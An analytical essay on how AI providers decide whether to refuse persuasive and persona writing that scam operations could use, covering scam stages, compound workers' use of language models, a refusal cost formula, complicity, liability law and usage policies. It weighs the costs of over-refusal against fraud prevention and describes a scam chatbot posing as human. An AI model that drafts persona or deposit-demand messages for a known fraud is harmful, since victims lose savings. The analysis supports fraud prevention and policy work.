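# When AI should refuse persuasive and persona writing that could feed fraud

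## How scam operations use ordinary writing

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write a recruiter's first message to a candidate, a reply on a dating app, a translation, or the life story of a game character. Fraud operations ask for the same kinds of text. A provider, the company that runs a model, therefore has to decide where to set its refusal line, the point at which the model or the company turns down a request, a product or a customer.

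Deciding whether to refuse is hardest for persuasive writing, which tries to get a reader to do something, and persona writing, which is written in the voice of someone else, real or invented. Both have everyday business and personal uses, but a scam also needs both from its first message. The harm comes from the operation that uses the text, and a model usually handles one request at a time, with little information about that operation.

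### Romance, investment and job scams

In a traditional romance scam, the fraudster poses as a romantic partner and asks for money, often to meet an invented crisis. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds a romantic or friendly bond over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, prefer the term "romance-baiting" to the more common "pig butchering", which they consider dehumanising. The losses can be ruinous. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, describe a widower, Simon, who went online for company after his wife of 43 years died and met "Emily" almost immediately. Over the next few months, the person using that name stole $800,000 from him.

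A task scam is a fake job that offers pay for trivial online tasks, then requires the victim to pay to release earnings that do not exist. According to Military Consumer, a US government advice site, an app shows a growing tally of earnings as the victim completes tasks. Eventually the platform requires a deposit, usually in cryptocurrency, before it will release the next set of tasks or the money. Reported losses to job scams of all kinds more than tripled from 2020 to 2023, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed a significant part of that growth to task scams.

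The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with losses of $15.9 billion. The 2025 figures for the scams relevant here follow.

| Kind of scam | Complaints to the FBI | Losses reported to the FBI | Part of those FBI losses where the complaint mentions AI | Losses reported to the FTC |
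|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $632 million | $7.9 billion |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $19 million | $1.48 billion |
| Job | 24,688 | $363 million | $13 million | $518 million (January to September) |

The FTC consumer alert that gives the romance total prints it as $1.48 "million". This must be an error for "billion", because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* used the same agency's database and found that losses had passed $1.16 billion by the end of September. The nine-month job figure comes from the same article, and it already exceeds the $501 million that the FTC counted for job and employment-agency scams in all of 2024. KPRC's *The job offer may be fake* (2026) gives more than $150 million for the last quarter of 2025, but that figure also covers bogus business opportunities, so adding it to the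 nine-month figure would not give a full-year total for job scams. The FBI's column can't be added to the FTC's either, since a victim can report the same loss to both.

The categories also overlap. The FBI counts $7.2 billion of cryptocurrency fraud as "investment" fraud, but its description of that fraud includes approaches through dating apps. The investment figure therefore probably includes much romance-baiting, and the romance figure understates the losses from scams that rely on false intimacy.

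None of these figures isolates AI's role. The FBI introduced its "AI related" tag for 2025, and the tag depends on what the complaint mentions. The gap between $632 million and the full investment total could mean that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, as the FBI concludes, or that many of the scams used no AI. The tag also covers more than text. Its investment cases include fake videos of celebrities, and its employment cases include job applicants who disguise their voices in interviews to get into company networks, which is a fraud on employers and has little to do with fake recruiters.

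### Contact, trust and extraction

All of these scams have three stages. The fraudster reaches the target in the contact stage, wins the target's confidence in the trust stage, and takes the money in the extraction stage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the stages ping, zing and sting, while academic work such as that of Gressel and colleagues calls them hook, line and sinker. But "zing" covers any strong emotion, including greed or alarm, and can come in the first message, whereas "line" means the slow building of a relationship.

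Scam operators try to reach large numbers of people by sending "wrong number" texts, setting up profiles on dating and social media sites, or buying advertisements. Nearly 60% of people who told the FTC they had lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media. The agency notes that scammers there can target people by age and interests with the same advertising tools that real businesses use. The first few exchanges are also used to screen people. According to Gressel and colleagues, operators ask about work, family, hobbies and investment experience, drop people who have little money or persistent doubts, and invite the rest to continue on an encrypted messaging app.

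The trust stage takes longest. The operator writes every day, remembers details, shares the invented history of a persona who is usually attractive and self-made, and gradually brings up the persona's financial expertise. The extraction stage is much shorter, and different people carry it out.

Those people work in scam compounds, guarded sites that house one or more fraud companies. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many of the workers are victims themselves. The Mekong Club's *Unmasking Scam Centers* (2026) describes criminal networks that recruit or coerce people into the work under exploitative conditions. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts to reconstruct the structure of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. There, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust, while the other 13% were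 managers who handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems. The percentages come from that division alone, but insiders elsewhere also described junior staff passing victims to senior staff once trust was secure.

Nearly everything the junior staff do is writing or translation. They fill in profiles, send openers, keep up dozens of conversations and follow a playbook, sometimes by copying and pasting from it. The insiders described three routine uses of language models in this work:

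- polishing a rough draft into a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional;
- translating messages into the target's language;
- drafting the next reply from a pasted chat history.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for relatively simple help, especially translation. Some operations also asked for detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts, and then for social media posts in those experts' voices. Others used it for office work, including schedules, internal announcements, and desk and dormitory allocations. In a Cambodian operation that OpenAI shut down, staff used the model to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

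Senior staff also use models for extraction, but those requests are much easier to recognize as fraud than requests from the first two stages. For example, a message that demands a deposit before a customer can withdraw earnings is suspicious on its face.

### The same words from two senders

Suppose that a user asks a model for a short, friendly note to a possible job candidate, and the model writes this:

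> Hi Maya, I recruit for a mid-sized logistics company and came across your profile. We're hiring remote customer-support staff, and your experience looks like a good fit. Would you have fifteen minutes for a call this week?

A recruiting agency could send that note to forty people on a Monday morning. A task-scam operator could send it as well, without changing a word. Now suppose that another user pastes in a match's message about a weekend of baking and asks for help with a warm answer:

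> That sounds like a perfect Sunday. I tried making bread once and my neighbour still brings it up. What are you baking next?

The user might be shy, or might be writing in a second language. The user might also be a worker in a compound who has thirty such conversations open. What separates the honest sender from the fraudster in each case is a set of facts about the world:

- whether the job exists, or whether the person in the dating profile does;
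- who the sender is, and under how many other names the same sender is writing;
- who will ask for money later on, and on what pretext.

None of these facts is in the text, so a more capable model would not find them by reading more closely. If honest senders and fraudsters are equally likely to want a given message, seeing it does not change the odds of fraud. Those odds depend on the base rate, the share of all requests of that kind that come from fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues make a similar point about the trust stage, calling empathetic, supportive conversation "benign in isolation".

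Agencies' advice to the public relies on the same missing facts, namely how a message is sent and what follows it. Military Consumer tells job-seekers to ignore unexpected texts or WhatsApp messages about jobs and never to pay in order to get paid. People who receive such a message can follow this advice because they can see how it arrived and whether anyone asks them to pay, but a model drafting it often doesn't know where it will go or what will follow.

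Some scam messages are suspicious on their own. OpenAI describes one fraud network that sent cold text messages promising implausibly high returns for little work, and a careful reader could object to that promise without knowing anything about the sender. A request can also reveal more than the finished text does. A user who wants a reply drafted may paste in weeks of conversation in which talk of an investment platform has already begun. The text is therefore least informative in short, early messages, and becomes more informative as the exchange grows longer and closer to a payment.

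### Who can see what, and where a refusal can happen

The missing facts do exist somewhere, but they are scattered among several parties:

- The model has the text of one exchange, including whatever the user pasted in.
- The operator, a business or developer that builds a product on a provider's model, can see what its own users do inside that product.
- The provider can see an account and the requests that come from it over time.
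- The messaging platform can see which accounts contact which recipients, and how many.
- The bank or cryptocurrency exchange can see the payment.

(An "operator" from here on is always a business or developer of this kind, never a scam worker.)

Fraudsters benefit from gaps in what a provider can see. Gressel and colleagues say that scammers move to an encrypted app early partly because doing so takes the conversation away from the safeguards of the social media site where it began. The provider may not see a compound's internal business either. The Online Journalism Awards' *He leaked the secrets of a Southeast Asian scam compound* recounts how a worker gave WIRED screen recordings of one compound's WhatsApp conversations, which yielded 4,000 pages of chat between workers and their bosses.

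The parties can do more when they share information. OpenAI reports that it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, each shared information about scammers that helped with further investigation and enforcement. It also says that WhatsApp banned investment groups linked to a network that had used OpenAI's models to help write its text messages. The FBI says that its complaint centre can sometimes alert financial institutions quickly enough for them to freeze a victim's funds.

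On the AI side, refusal can happen in four places. The model can decline in its reply. A content filter, a separate program that labels text as allowed or disallowed, can block the request or the answer. In a deployment, which is a single product built on the model, the operator can narrow what the product does through the system prompt, the standing instructions that end users normally do not see. The provider can also decline to serve the product at all. Finally, account-level enforcement responds to a customer's pattern of use over time rather than to a single request, usually with a ban.

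The deployment matters because the operator may be the fraudster. The Cambodian operation mentioned above ran an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent men on to Telegram, where human workers joined in. It used OpenAI's models through both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. OpenAI banned a cluster of the accounts and one API customer. An honest companion app might also give its chatbot a flirtatious persona, so the persona alone would not have been enough to identify the operation as a scam. OpenAI could also see staff reports with an estimated final payment for each target, and a few users who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

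A provider that reviews a whole account thus has far more evidence than a model that sees one message, but the evidence comes later. The model can refuse to write the recruiter's note. By the time the account shows a pattern, its owner may have sent the note to thousands of people.

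## Arguments for drawing the line at the text, the purpose, the deployment or the account

A provider could draw the line for refusals in at least five places. It could refuse text that is harmful in itself, refuse users who reveal a fraudulent purpose, or refuse to write certain features, such as false credentials. It could also write freely but judge the account or deployment as a whole, or limit bulk and persona tools to customers whose identity it has checked. A provider can combine these lines, but each has gaps. The recruiter's note to Maya and the dating reply about baking are good tests of all five.

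### The five lines and the two messages

Under the narrowest line, the model considers only the text it would produce. It refuses to write a message demanding a deposit before earnings are released, but it writes both the note to Maya and the baking reply. This line blocks much of the writing for the extraction stage but very little for the contact and trust stages, which need the most writing. It burdens few honest people, mostly those who need realistic scam text, such as a bank's fraud trainer or a crime novelist.

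If the line is drawn at the user's purpose, the model also considers the rest of the conversation. It refuses a note it would otherwise write if the user mentions that the logistics company does not exist. It also refuses the baking reply if the user explains that the match is one of thirty people on a list of investment prospects. Some fraudsters are this careless, including the few who told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer". But a fraudster loses little by not revealing the purpose, so this line mainly catches the careless and the inexperienced. It has little effect on honest users as long as the model refuses only when the purpose is plain, but it affects them more if the model starts to infer fraud from clumsy English or any mention of money.

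A provider could instead refuse writing with particular features: a false identity, false credentials, a demand for payment on a false ground, or a denial of being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. US telemarketing law works partly in this way, and it treats a false reason for paying much more strictly than an assumed name. According to *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, the FTC's guide to the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a seller can't claim to need a bank account number only for identification and then charge the account. A seller may, however, use a fictitious business name if it has registered the name with the state.

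A regulator can check such statements against the facts, but a model usually can't check whether Maya's recruiter has a job to offer. In the baking reply, the model made up the story about the bread and the neighbour, so the reply contains a small falsehood whoever sends it, unless the story happens to be true of the user. A ban on all false statements would block the shy user along with the scam worker, and limiting the ban to false statements about money would let both through.

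Denials of being an AI raise a similar difficulty. A chatbot that claims to be human when someone sincerely asks gives a false answer, and the model running it has the question in its input. But if a person on a dating app asks a model to draft "I'm a real person, I promise", the statement is true, even when that person works in a scam compound. Drawing the line at a feature of the text works best where the request itself shows that the claim is false, for example when a user who admits to having no licence asks for a profile as a licensed investment adviser. If a provider applied that line to every invented person, it would burden novelists, game designers and companion apps.

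A provider that judges the account or deployment would let the model write both messages and then look at what else the customer does. Forty notes like Maya's on a Monday are normal for a recruiting agency, but not if they come from fourteen differently named recruiters and are followed by messages about deposits. Likewise, a shy dater has one name and one biography, while a scam worker may have several. Judging the whole account or deployment can catch operations whose messages are all harmless when read alone, because the provider can combine weak signals from many messages. It misses the first messages, as well as operations that spread their work over many accounts or use several providers. It also burdens customers differently, because all of them have to accept some review of their use, and any whom the provider bans by mistake lose the whole service.

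Single requests would not require verification, so anyone could get the note to Maya or the baking reply. Only a customer with a confirmed identity could send the note to thousands of people through the API or run dozens of personas that chat with strangers. This makes an automated operation harder to run and gives investigators a name to start from. It does much less to stop workers who type into ordinary chat accounts one conversation at a time, and a front company with real papers could pass the check. Among honest users, it would most burden new businesses, people without the right documents, and those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

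### The expected cost of a refusal

Some of these trade-offs fit into a simple rule. Refuse when

p × h × c > (1 − p) × b

Here p is the base rate of fraud among requests of this kind, h is the harm per fraudulent request served, and c is the share of that harm that a refusal prevents, allowing for refused fraudsters who get the same text from another model, a template or a human writer. The loss from refusing an honest user is b. The left side is the average harm that a refusal prevents, and the right side is the average loss to honest users.

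These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that one in 500 requests for a short recruiting message is fraudulent (p = 0.002), that serving each fraudulent request leads to $500 of harm, and that refusing it prevents a tenth of that harm (c = 0.1). The $500 could represent one victim losing $50,000 to an operation that used the model a hundred times. Among 100,000 such requests, 200 come from fraudsters and 99,800 from honest users. Refusing them all prevents 200 × $500 × 0.1 = $10,000 of harm, or about ten cents per honest user. Refusal is therefore worthwhile only if b, the loss to each honest user who is refused, is below about ten cents. For someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, one minute spent rewriting the request costs 25 cents. On these numbers, the model should write the note to Maya.

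The same rule can be rearranged to give the ceiling on b directly:

b < [p / (1 − p)] × h × c

The fraction in brackets is the odds of fraud. A clue that is fifty times as common in fraudulent requests as in honest ones multiplies those odds by fifty, which raises the ceiling from ten cents to five dollars. The text of the note to Maya contains no such clue, so the ceiling stays at ten cents.

| Change to the example | Refusal pays if refusing an honest user costs less than | Line that benefits |
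|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | None, unless a refusal costs honest users almost nothing |
| The user reveals a fraudulent purpose, so p = 0.9 | $450 | Purpose |
| The request has a feature fifty times as common in fraud, so p is about 0.09 | $5 | Features |
| The text demands a payment that victims often make, so h = $20,000 | $4 | Text |
| The provider's action disrupts the operation, so c = 0.5 | $0.50 | Account |
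| A template would serve the fraudster almost as well, so c = 0.01 | $0.01 | None |

In practice, several inputs change together. A demand for a deposit has both a higher p and a higher h, so the case for refusing is much stronger at the extraction stage than at the contact stage.

Changing b changes the amount a provider compares with the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. Verification can keep b low when one check covers many messages. If an identity check costs an agency $20 of staff time and the agency then sends 2,000 messages, the check costs one cent a message, well under the ten-cent ceiling. For a sole trader who sends ten messages, it costs $2 a message, which is far over the ceiling. The rule therefore supports checks for bulk tools but not for occasional use. A model can also lower b by refusing only part of a request. For instance, it might write the adviser's profile without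 the false licence, which burdens an honest user less than a flat refusal.

Bans have to be decided account by account. Suppose the evidence implies an 80% chance that an account is being used for fraud. If it is, its future requests would lead to $50,000 of harm, and a ban would prevent 30% of that. The ban therefore prevents an expected $12,000 of harm. Since there is a 20% chance that the customer is honest, the ban is worthwhile unless it would cost an honest customer more than $60,000. This calculation excludes any harm the operation did before the provider had the evidence.

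The rule treats each decision as a policy towards everyone who sends the same request, an idea also found in providers' written rules, but it does not measure the total amount of fraud that a line would stop. Refusing people who announce a scam passes the test easily, yet may stop very little fraud if most fraudsters never announce one. The rule also counts a dollar stolen from a widower's savings the same as a dollar of inconvenience spread over thousands of users. Someone who thinks that ruin matters more than its dollar value can raise h, but with the other inputs unchanged, h would have to increase tenfold to justify a refusal that costs each honest user a dollar.

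### "They would get it elsewhere"

Much depends on c, which a provider can hardly measure because it doesn't see what a fraudster does after a refusal. According to the substitution argument, c is close to zero for ordinary writing. Scam workers already copy openers from playbooks, other companies sell similar models, and no provider can ban someone from a model they run on their own computer. If c is that low, refusals mostly inconvenience honest people.

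This argument is persuasive for the note to Maya, which any English speaker could write in two minutes. It is weaker for work that a template can't do, such as fluent translation in both directions across thirty conversations, or a reply that mentions a detail from last Tuesday. A worker who loses a good tool for these tasks may find another, but the replacement can be slower, worse or more expensive. Any harm that this friction prevents is included in c. Closing an account may cause more friction than refusing a message, especially when the operation has built the model into its own software. The provider can also share what it has learned with other companies, as OpenAI and Meta did.

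The argument also depends on what other providers do. Suppose five companies offer equally good models and none refuses. If one company started refusing, almost nothing would change, because four alternatives would remain. If all five refused, fraudsters would be left with whatever they could download or write by hand, and the joint effect might be considerable. A provider that sets its line by its own c alone will therefore tend to refuse too little, at least if its example or an agreement could lead others to refuse too.

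Honest users, like fraudsters, can go elsewhere if refused. If switching is easy, a refusal prevents little fraud but also does little harm to honest people, so both c and b fall. The comparison between them then depends on who switches more readily. Professional fraudsters probably do, since they do this work all day and have colleagues who know the tools, while a shy person who asked for help once may give up. On the whole, substitution weakens the case for refusing common messages more than the case for acting against known operations.

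### Complicity

Some people would object to this accounting because they think a company should not help a fraudster even if its help makes no difference. Philosophers call sharing in someone else's wrong complicity. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that people can be mixed up in another's wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others. According to *What is complicity?*, an online summary of their account, helpers are complicit when they know about the wrong and know that they are contributing to it. They bear no blame if their contribution was involuntary. Otherwise, they bear more blame the more they contributed and the more they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

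The size of a contribution to a wrong depends partly on whether the wrong could have happened without it. Another summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, calls a contribution essential if the harm would not have happened without it in any similar situation, as when someone smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin. A contribution is potentially essential if it was necessary for some of the ways the harm could have happened but not others, as with a back-up assassin who might have had to fire. Most model-written openers seem potentially essential at best, because a worker with a playbook can do without them. A translation tool that lets supervisors direct staff who speak another language may come closer to being essential.

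Complicity seems to require some causal role, so a provider might again object that "they would get it elsewhere". The legal philosopher John Gardner describes a part of morality that concerns one's own participation in wrongs that will be committed anyway, and asks how a person can be implicated in something without making any difference to it. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) builds on a principle of the philosopher Christopher Kutz to argue that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are blameworthy whether or not they succeed in contributing causally to it. On this view, a provider that knows a customer runs a scam compound could not excuse itself by pointing out that the compound has other suppliers.

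But Lawson requires the participation to be knowing, and neither the model nor the provider can identify the sender of the note to Maya as a fraudster. The provider knows only that some small share of such notes will go to victims. If that were enough for complicity, postal services, telephone companies and language teachers would also be complicit in fraud. The complicity argument therefore supports drawing the line at the stated purpose, and at the account once the evidence is strong, but it gives little reason to refuse either of the two example messages.

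However, a provider can't defend itself entirely by saying it didn't know a customer was a fraudster. A review of Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* notes that people deciding whether to help want to know whether helping would be justified, not merely excused. A provider choosing a policy is in the same position, because it knows in advance that some customers will be fraudsters and it decides how hard to look for them. Not knowing about a particular customer may excuse a single reply, but it doesn't justify a policy of never checking.

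Lepora and Goodin also provide the best reply to someone who would refuse everything that might help a scam. They accept that complicity, while still wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. In the humanitarian work that concerns them, for example, an aid agency may have to let a warlord take some provisions because otherwise other people would starve. A provider that cannot serve 99,800 honest users without also serving 200 unidentified fraudsters is in a similar position. This defence no longer applies once the provider has identified a fraudster, because it can close that account and go on serving everyone else.

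### Honesty

According to the objection from honesty, building a persona to make a reader believe something false is wrong whatever follows. Suppose someone exchanges messages for four months with a charming engineer who does not exist, becomes suspicious when the talk turns to investments, and pays nothing. This person has lost no money, but it would be strange to say that nobody wronged them. On this view, a model that drafts the engineer's messages takes part in the deception from the first message.

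English law partly takes this approach. Section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* makes it fraud to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. According to the Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act, the gain or loss need not happen. But the intended gain or loss must be of money or other property, so a lie told only to win affection would fall outside the offence.

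Two replies have some force. The first is that the user who sends a message makes its claims, and the drafter asserts nothing. A ghostwriter who takes instructions in good faith isn't lying when the client turns out to have lied. This reply fails once the drafter knows that the claim is false and that the reader will rely on it, so the question is again what the drafter knows. The second reply is that people have good reasons to invent identities. Readers of a novel know that the narrator is made up, and users of a companion app normally know that the character is an AI. Even when the audience doesn't know, an author may use a pen name, and a woman may withhold her real name on a dating app until she trusts a match. A rule against all personas that create a false belief would prohibit some of the precautions that protect people from fraud and stalking.

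A narrower version of the objection still holds. The FTC's guide to the telemarketing rule defines information as "material" if it is likely to affect someone's choice to buy or donate. A similar test would separate a pen name from an invented adviser with an invented record of returns. It would also explain why the false job matters much more than the false bread. Honesty may require a small change to the baking reply rather than a refusal. The model could leave out the anecdote and ask the user for a true one. Although a scam worker would supply a false story, an honest user would send a message that was actually theirs.

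### What a supplier must know to be liable

Courts dealt with suppliers who had both honest and criminal customers long before language models existed. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered defendants who had sold materials such as sugar and cans to illegal distillers. It held that a seller who knew the materials would be used to make illicit spirits, but did not know of a conspiracy to make them, was not part of that conspiracy.

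In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a mail-order drug wholesaler. Direct Sales supplied morphine to Dr. John Tate, a physician in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939, the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It also offered large quantity discounts and kept selling in bulk after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that convicted physicians were using it as a source.

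The Court required both that the seller clearly knew the buyer meant to use the goods illegally and that it intended to further that use. Volume helped to prove knowledge, and the company's efforts to increase Tate's orders helped to prove intent. The Court said that quantity sales and sudden growth in orders could be conclusive for morphine, although they would be innocent or at most suspicious for unrestricted goods such as sugar. It also accepted that a casual seller might be quite careless, or strongly suspect a buyer, without joining a conspiracy.

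By this analogy, friendly prose is like sugar, so high volume alone would be weak evidence against a customer who orders recruiting notes. Volume together with many false names and requests for deposits would be much stronger evidence. The case also shows a weakness of drawing the line at verification. Tate was a registered physician who used the official order forms, and the Court rejected Direct Sales's argument that collecting a signed form for each sale fulfilled its duty. A verified customer can still commit crimes, so a provider that has checked someone's papers still has reason to watch what the customer does.

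For general-purpose services, the leading recent case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies for aiding and abetting terrorism. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the U.S. Supreme Court's standard as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS supporters used their platforms and failed to remove them, but this was not enough to make them liable. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts consider both how knowing the help was and how substantial it was, and that less of one requires more of the other. The Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied the same principles to gun makers. Ordinary merchants do not become liable just because they know that some fraction of their customers,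 like the 200 unidentified fraudsters in the worked example, will misuse their goods. The Court also remarked that responsible manufacturers might well impose controls on their distributors, so the absence of liability does not settle what a careful company should do.

Courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a passive service of this sort. The social media companies at most "stood back and watched", in the Court's phrase, whereas a model writes the message that the fraudster sends. However, the Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* limited providers' liability for their users' copyright infringement. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright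 Liability* (2026), sees possible implications for generative AI. Florida is testing the question in criminal law. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in April 2026 over a fatal shooting at Florida State University, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may count as a principal. That case concerns violence, so its result may not fully apply to fraud.

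The UK statute deals with tools for fraud more directly. Section 6 makes it an offence to possess any article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the Home Office's notes, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended someone to use the article for fraud, but need not prove that they had a particular fraud in mind. Section 7 sets a maximum of ten years for anyone who makes or supplies an article knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for use in fraud, or intending it to be used to commit or assist fraud. Electronic data counts as an article, and the notes give the example of draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays in the hope of receiving a larger sum.

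So the note to Maya could be an article for use in fraud when it is saved on a scam worker's laptop but not when the identical file is on a recruiter's, because the possessor's intention is different. For a supplier, section 7 requires knowledge or intent, and suspicion is not enough. A provider that writes the note for an unknown customer would seem to have neither. Its position would be very different if it knew that a customer had ordered a set of messages for a fake job scheme and supplied them anyway. Given that knowledge, the Act does not also require the supplier to want the scheme to succeed, unlike the conspiracy law in *Direct Sales*.

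All of these tests give a supplier some reason not to look closely, since it can't be liable for what it never learns. US telemarketing law reduces that incentive. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) prohibits anyone from substantially assisting a telemarketer if they know, or "consciously [avoid] knowing", that the telemarketer is breaking the main provisions of its telemarketing rule. According to Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Chapman* (2013), an appeals court upheld an order for $1,682,950 in damages against a woman found liable under this standard for assisting sellers of bogus help with grants. The FTC has applied the same reasoning to general-purpose communications. State AG Report's *FTC to VoIP Service Providers* describes its warning to 19 internet-phone companies that it might take legal action if they ignored illegal telemarketing on their networks. The rule covers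 telemarketing, so it may not apply to a romance scam conducted by chat. If its standard were applied to AI providers, though, a model could still write the note to Maya for a stranger, but the provider would be taking a risk if it ignored clear signs that the account behind the note was running a scam.

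## What providers' written rules say

AI companies have already chosen among these lines in two kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may use a provider's models for, and customers who break it can lose access. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describes how the model should decide what to do. Usage policies draw the line mainly at the customer's purpose. That purpose is often unclear from a single conversation, so behaviour documents also cover how the model should act without that information.

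### The usage policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, address fraud in a single phrase that bars any use of its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more than a dozen clauses that could apply to a scam operation. Its effective date is 12 November 2026, according to the page *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

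The table compares these with two older policies, the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models.

| What the rule turns on | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2024) | Meta, for Llama 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purpose | "deceit, fraud, scams" | "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content for fraudulent activities" | Bars fraud, scams and other deception | Bars generating or furthering fraud |
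| Content of the text | Bars claims that the AI itself holds professional credentials | Bars falsified documents and misrepresented credentials | Bars misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas | Bars fake reviews |
| Pretending to be human | "deceit" in the general policy, with a stricter rule for agents | "bots that claim to be human" | Bars claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone made the output | Bars presenting output as human-generated |
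| Impersonating a real person or firm | "impersonation" | "Impersonate real individuals or entities" in order to mislead | Bars undisclosed impersonation of a person in order to deceive | Bars impersonation without consent or legal right |
| Spam or volume | "spam" | "generation or distribution of spam" | Bars spam | Bars spam |
| Type of business or activity | "real money gambling", political campaigning | No industry barred outright; pyramid schemes and predatory lending barred as exploitation | Bars help in getting illegal or regulated goods | Bars unlicensed professional practice |

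All four companies prohibit fraud, whatever the text looks like. A recruiting agency may ask for the note to Maya, but a task-scam operator who asks for the same note breaks the rules. To enforce these rules, a provider can use any evidence it has of the user's purpose, including the staff reports and tax questions that OpenAI found in the Cambodian operation's accounts.

The rules on volume are much less definite. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines spam or gives a message threshold in its policy. If an agency sends forty nearly identical notes about jobs to people who never asked for them, the notes could count as spam in the everyday sense, although few people would object to them if the jobs were real. Anthropic's ban on coordinating malicious activity across several accounts is more useful against scam operations that spread out their work. OpenAI requires its approval for any service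 that gives third parties direct access to its models, which could make it harder for a banned customer to come back through a reseller.

Anthropic's policy also covers some cases in which nobody loses money. It prohibits products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm", but that wording might not cover a romance scammer who intends only to take money. The clauses on fake personas fit better. They would cover an automated version of the charming engineer even if the target never pays, because the target believes the engineer is a real person.

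A bank's fraud trainer who needs a realistic scam message is in a more awkward position. Anthropic has programmes that can loosen safeguards for verified customers, but the two it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, which would suit a large bank better than a small training firm.

Some developers set no such rules for people who download their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Meta restricts the use of Llama 4, but people can download that model too and run it on their own computers, where Meta has no account to monitor or close. Meta's rules therefore make little practical difference to a scam compound with its own hardware.

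### A stricter rule for agents

OpenAI has further guidance for ChatGPT agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) bars fake storefronts, false testimonials and the impersonation of people or organisations without consent. It also bars "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions".

The last rule covers much more than fraud. Suppose the shy dater lets the agent log in to the dating site, write the baking reply and send it. Read literally, the rule prohibits this because the match doesn't know that software wrote and sent the message, even though the dater is a real person with honest intentions. If the dater instead asks ChatGPT for a draft and pastes it into the app, no comparable disclosure rule applies, although the match reads the same words.

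A reason to treat the two differently is that someone who pastes in a reply has at least had the chance to read it, whereas an agent could keep thirty conversations going without anyone reading them. Disclosure would also do more harm to a scam than to most honest businesses. A customer may not mind that a shop's assistant is automated, but a romance scam depends on the target believing that their partner is human. Still, a disclosure rule would burden users who rely on the agent because of a disability or poor command of a language, and who might not want to explain that to a stranger.

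### How the rules changed

OpenAI used to control persuasive products before they launched. According to the changelog in its usage policies, the company clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts. By March 2022 it had a process called App Review. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. Checking how products are used after launch lets honest developers start sooner but may also give fraudulent ones time to operate. The latest revision left the fraud rule unchanged. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, child safety and high-stakes uses, national security, and resale of access.

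Anthropic's rules on deception changed more. The table compares three clauses in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), its *Usage Policy* (2024) and the current text.

| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human | Bars "presenting results as human-generated" or using them to convince people that they are talking to a person | Keeps both parts, but adds "when they are not" to the second | Bars fake personas or accounts used to "convince people they are interacting with a human when they are not" |
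| Fraud | "Generate content for fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware" | Adds that the content "can result in direct financial or psychological harm" | "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" fraud, with no condition about harm |
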